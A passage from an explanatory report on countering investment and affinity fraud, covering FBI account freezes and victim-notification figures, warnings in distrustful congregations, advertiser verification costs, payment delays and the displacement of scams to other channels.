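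The rate covers only cases that suited the method. The $1.16 billion was under 6 percent of the losses people reported to the FBI that year, and the frozen money was about 3 percent. Most cases have historically involved fake invoices and hijacked business email, where a company notices within a day or two that its supplier never got paid. The 2025 growth came from technical support scams and account takeovers. Only 64 of the 642 incidents with victims over 60 involved investments. Someone watching a fake investment balance grow has no reason to report anything for months, and by then the money has passed through several crypto wallets.

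Freezing an account can also help stop later thefts, a benefit not counted in the success rate. In March 2025 the team froze an account that had received $1.3 million from a Missouri home buyer. A month later a city government in Oregon sent more than $6 million to the same account, and the earlier freeze led the receiving bank to raise the alarm in time to recall the money. In Satyam and colleagues' simulation, mule accounts were the scammer's scarcest resource, and here losing one cost the criminals four times as much as the original theft.

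### Warning people who are still paying

Operation Level Up reaches victims earlier. Since January 2024, FBI agents, with help from the Secret Service, have used complaint data to identify and contact people caught in crypto investment scams. In 2025 they notified 3,780 people, 78 percent of whom did not know they were being defrauded. The FBI estimates that the notifications saved them $226 million, and agents referred 38 people for suicide intervention.

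The estimated savings come to about $60,000 for each person notified, or $77,000 for each of those who hadn't known they were being defrauded. The FBI's annual report doesn't explain how the bureau calculated the total, but its examples suggest that agents count money a victim was about to send. Agents stopped one man from cashing out $750,000 of retirement savings, a woman from selling her house to invest $500,000, and another victim from borrowing $400,000. About 300 cases of $750,000 would account for the whole estimate, so a small number of large cases may make up most of it.

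A planned payment is only a rough estimate of how much the warning saved. It is too high for victims who would have failed to get the loan or discovered the fraud themselves, and too low for those who would have gone on to borrow from relatives after sending the planned sum. The FBI could resolve much of this uncertainty without denying anyone help. Agents can't call everyone on the same day, so they could call people in random order and compare how much those called first and those still waiting sent over the same period. Crypto payments leave a public record, so the comparison wouldn't depend on anyone's memory.

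Even if the estimate is right, $226 million is about 3 percent of the $7.2 billion that Americans reported losing to crypto investment fraud in 2025. The operation's strength is that it reaches people while they are still deciding, as the labels in Ontario's trials did. Its warnings are also very specific, because the agent who calls knows where the money went.

### Warnings in communities that distrust officials

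No published study has tested whether official warnings work in a congregation or political movement that distrusts the government. The cases give reasons for doubt. When outsiders intervened, some promoters blamed Satan or a malicious competitor, which made the intervention look like evidence in their favour. If a fraudster has prepared followers for official hostility, the first call from a regulator will probably strengthen their loyalty.

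The 78 percent figure doesn't contradict this, because it counts the people who were unaware of the fraud when the FBI called, not those who believed the agent straight away. Most of them had also been courted alone by a stranger and had no congregation to tell them that the agent was lying. A bank's warning may work little better than the FBI's on people who bought gold because they distrust banks.

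A warning from the group's own leader benefits from the trust that the fraudster is trying to exploit, but it can fail to reach the right people. The Canadian recruiter warned her friends and asked them to report the hijacked account, but Lavery, who had worked with her years before, found out only when he called her about his loss. Her warnings probably spread through people she spoke to regularly, while the account could reach everyone she had ever added. A warning may also fail after it reaches someone, as Jennifer LeClaire's did with Sergio. A verified profile like Father Capó's at least gives followers something to check a suspicious account against.

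Leaders can also be the wrong people to ask, since some of them vouch for the promoter. Even an honest leader who recommended the investment has to admit a mistake that cost his friends money. A leader could avoid part of the problem by announcing early that he will never recommend an investment or ask for money in a private message. Any later endorsement in his name would contradict that announcement, whether it came from a deepfake, a stolen account or the leader himself after changing his mind.

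Researchers could test this with the harmless pitch suggested earlier for churches, adding a warning from a regulator in some congregations, one from the pastor in others, and none in the rest. Members of a congregation influence one another, so 100 of them provide less information than 100 strangers. If a modest 5 percent of the variation in responses lay between congregations, the trial would need about six times as many people as a trial of strangers, or around 2,600 for each version. That is 78 congregations of 100 members in all, which a national denomination could manage more easily than a university.

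### Cost, honest payments and displacement

Companies object that verifying advertisers is expensive. Meta decided against spending $2 billion to verify all of its advertisers, and a vendor that verifies advertisers for Google quoted Meta at least $20 each. Google has still verified over 90 percent of its advertisers, and Meta's documents say it could introduce the checks in any country in less than six weeks. Much of the revenue at risk comes from advertisers who would fail or avoid an identity check, and income from fraud is a weak reason not to require one. The burden on small, honest advertisers is a better objection. A new immigrant with a food stall may lack the right papers, so the rules need an alternative way to prove identity.

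Delaying payments mostly inconveniences honest people. Suppose, with invented figures, that 200 of every million large transfers go to scammers, and that a bank's system delays 70 percent of those and 1 percent of the rest. It would delay 140 scams and about 10,000 honest payments. If half of the delayed victims changed their minds and each saved $10,000, they would save $700,000 in total, or $70 for each honest customer who had to wait. Most people would probably accept a day's delay on a large transfer for that, but somebody about to lose a house purchase would not. The case for refusing payments outright is much weaker because honest customers would lose far more.

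Banks need to take particular care with communities that distrust them. If fifty members of a congregation pay the same new account in one week, they could be victims of affinity fraud or donors to a church roof appeal. Blocking a genuine appeal would deepen the distrust. Calling the church treasurer before blocking any payments would take the bank a few minutes.

The best-documented objection is that fraud moves elsewhere, which Meta measured in Taiwan. Gangs can also move from bank transfers to crypto, or from Facebook to an app with no safety staff. But moving takes effort, and the Chinese figures suggest that many fraudulent advertisers stayed away while the special team was working and returned when it stopped. Broader rules leave gangs fewer places to go, which is a reason to prefer one requirement across all large markets to rules that vary by market.

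Displacement could still harm small communities. Verification makes it harder to reach millions of strangers through advertisements, while AI models have made it easy to join a forum or a parish group and talk. Some fraudsters who lose their advertising accounts may turn to places where nobody checks identities. No regulator has looked for this shift, and the databases that might show it don't record whether a victim met the fraudster through an advertisement or a group.
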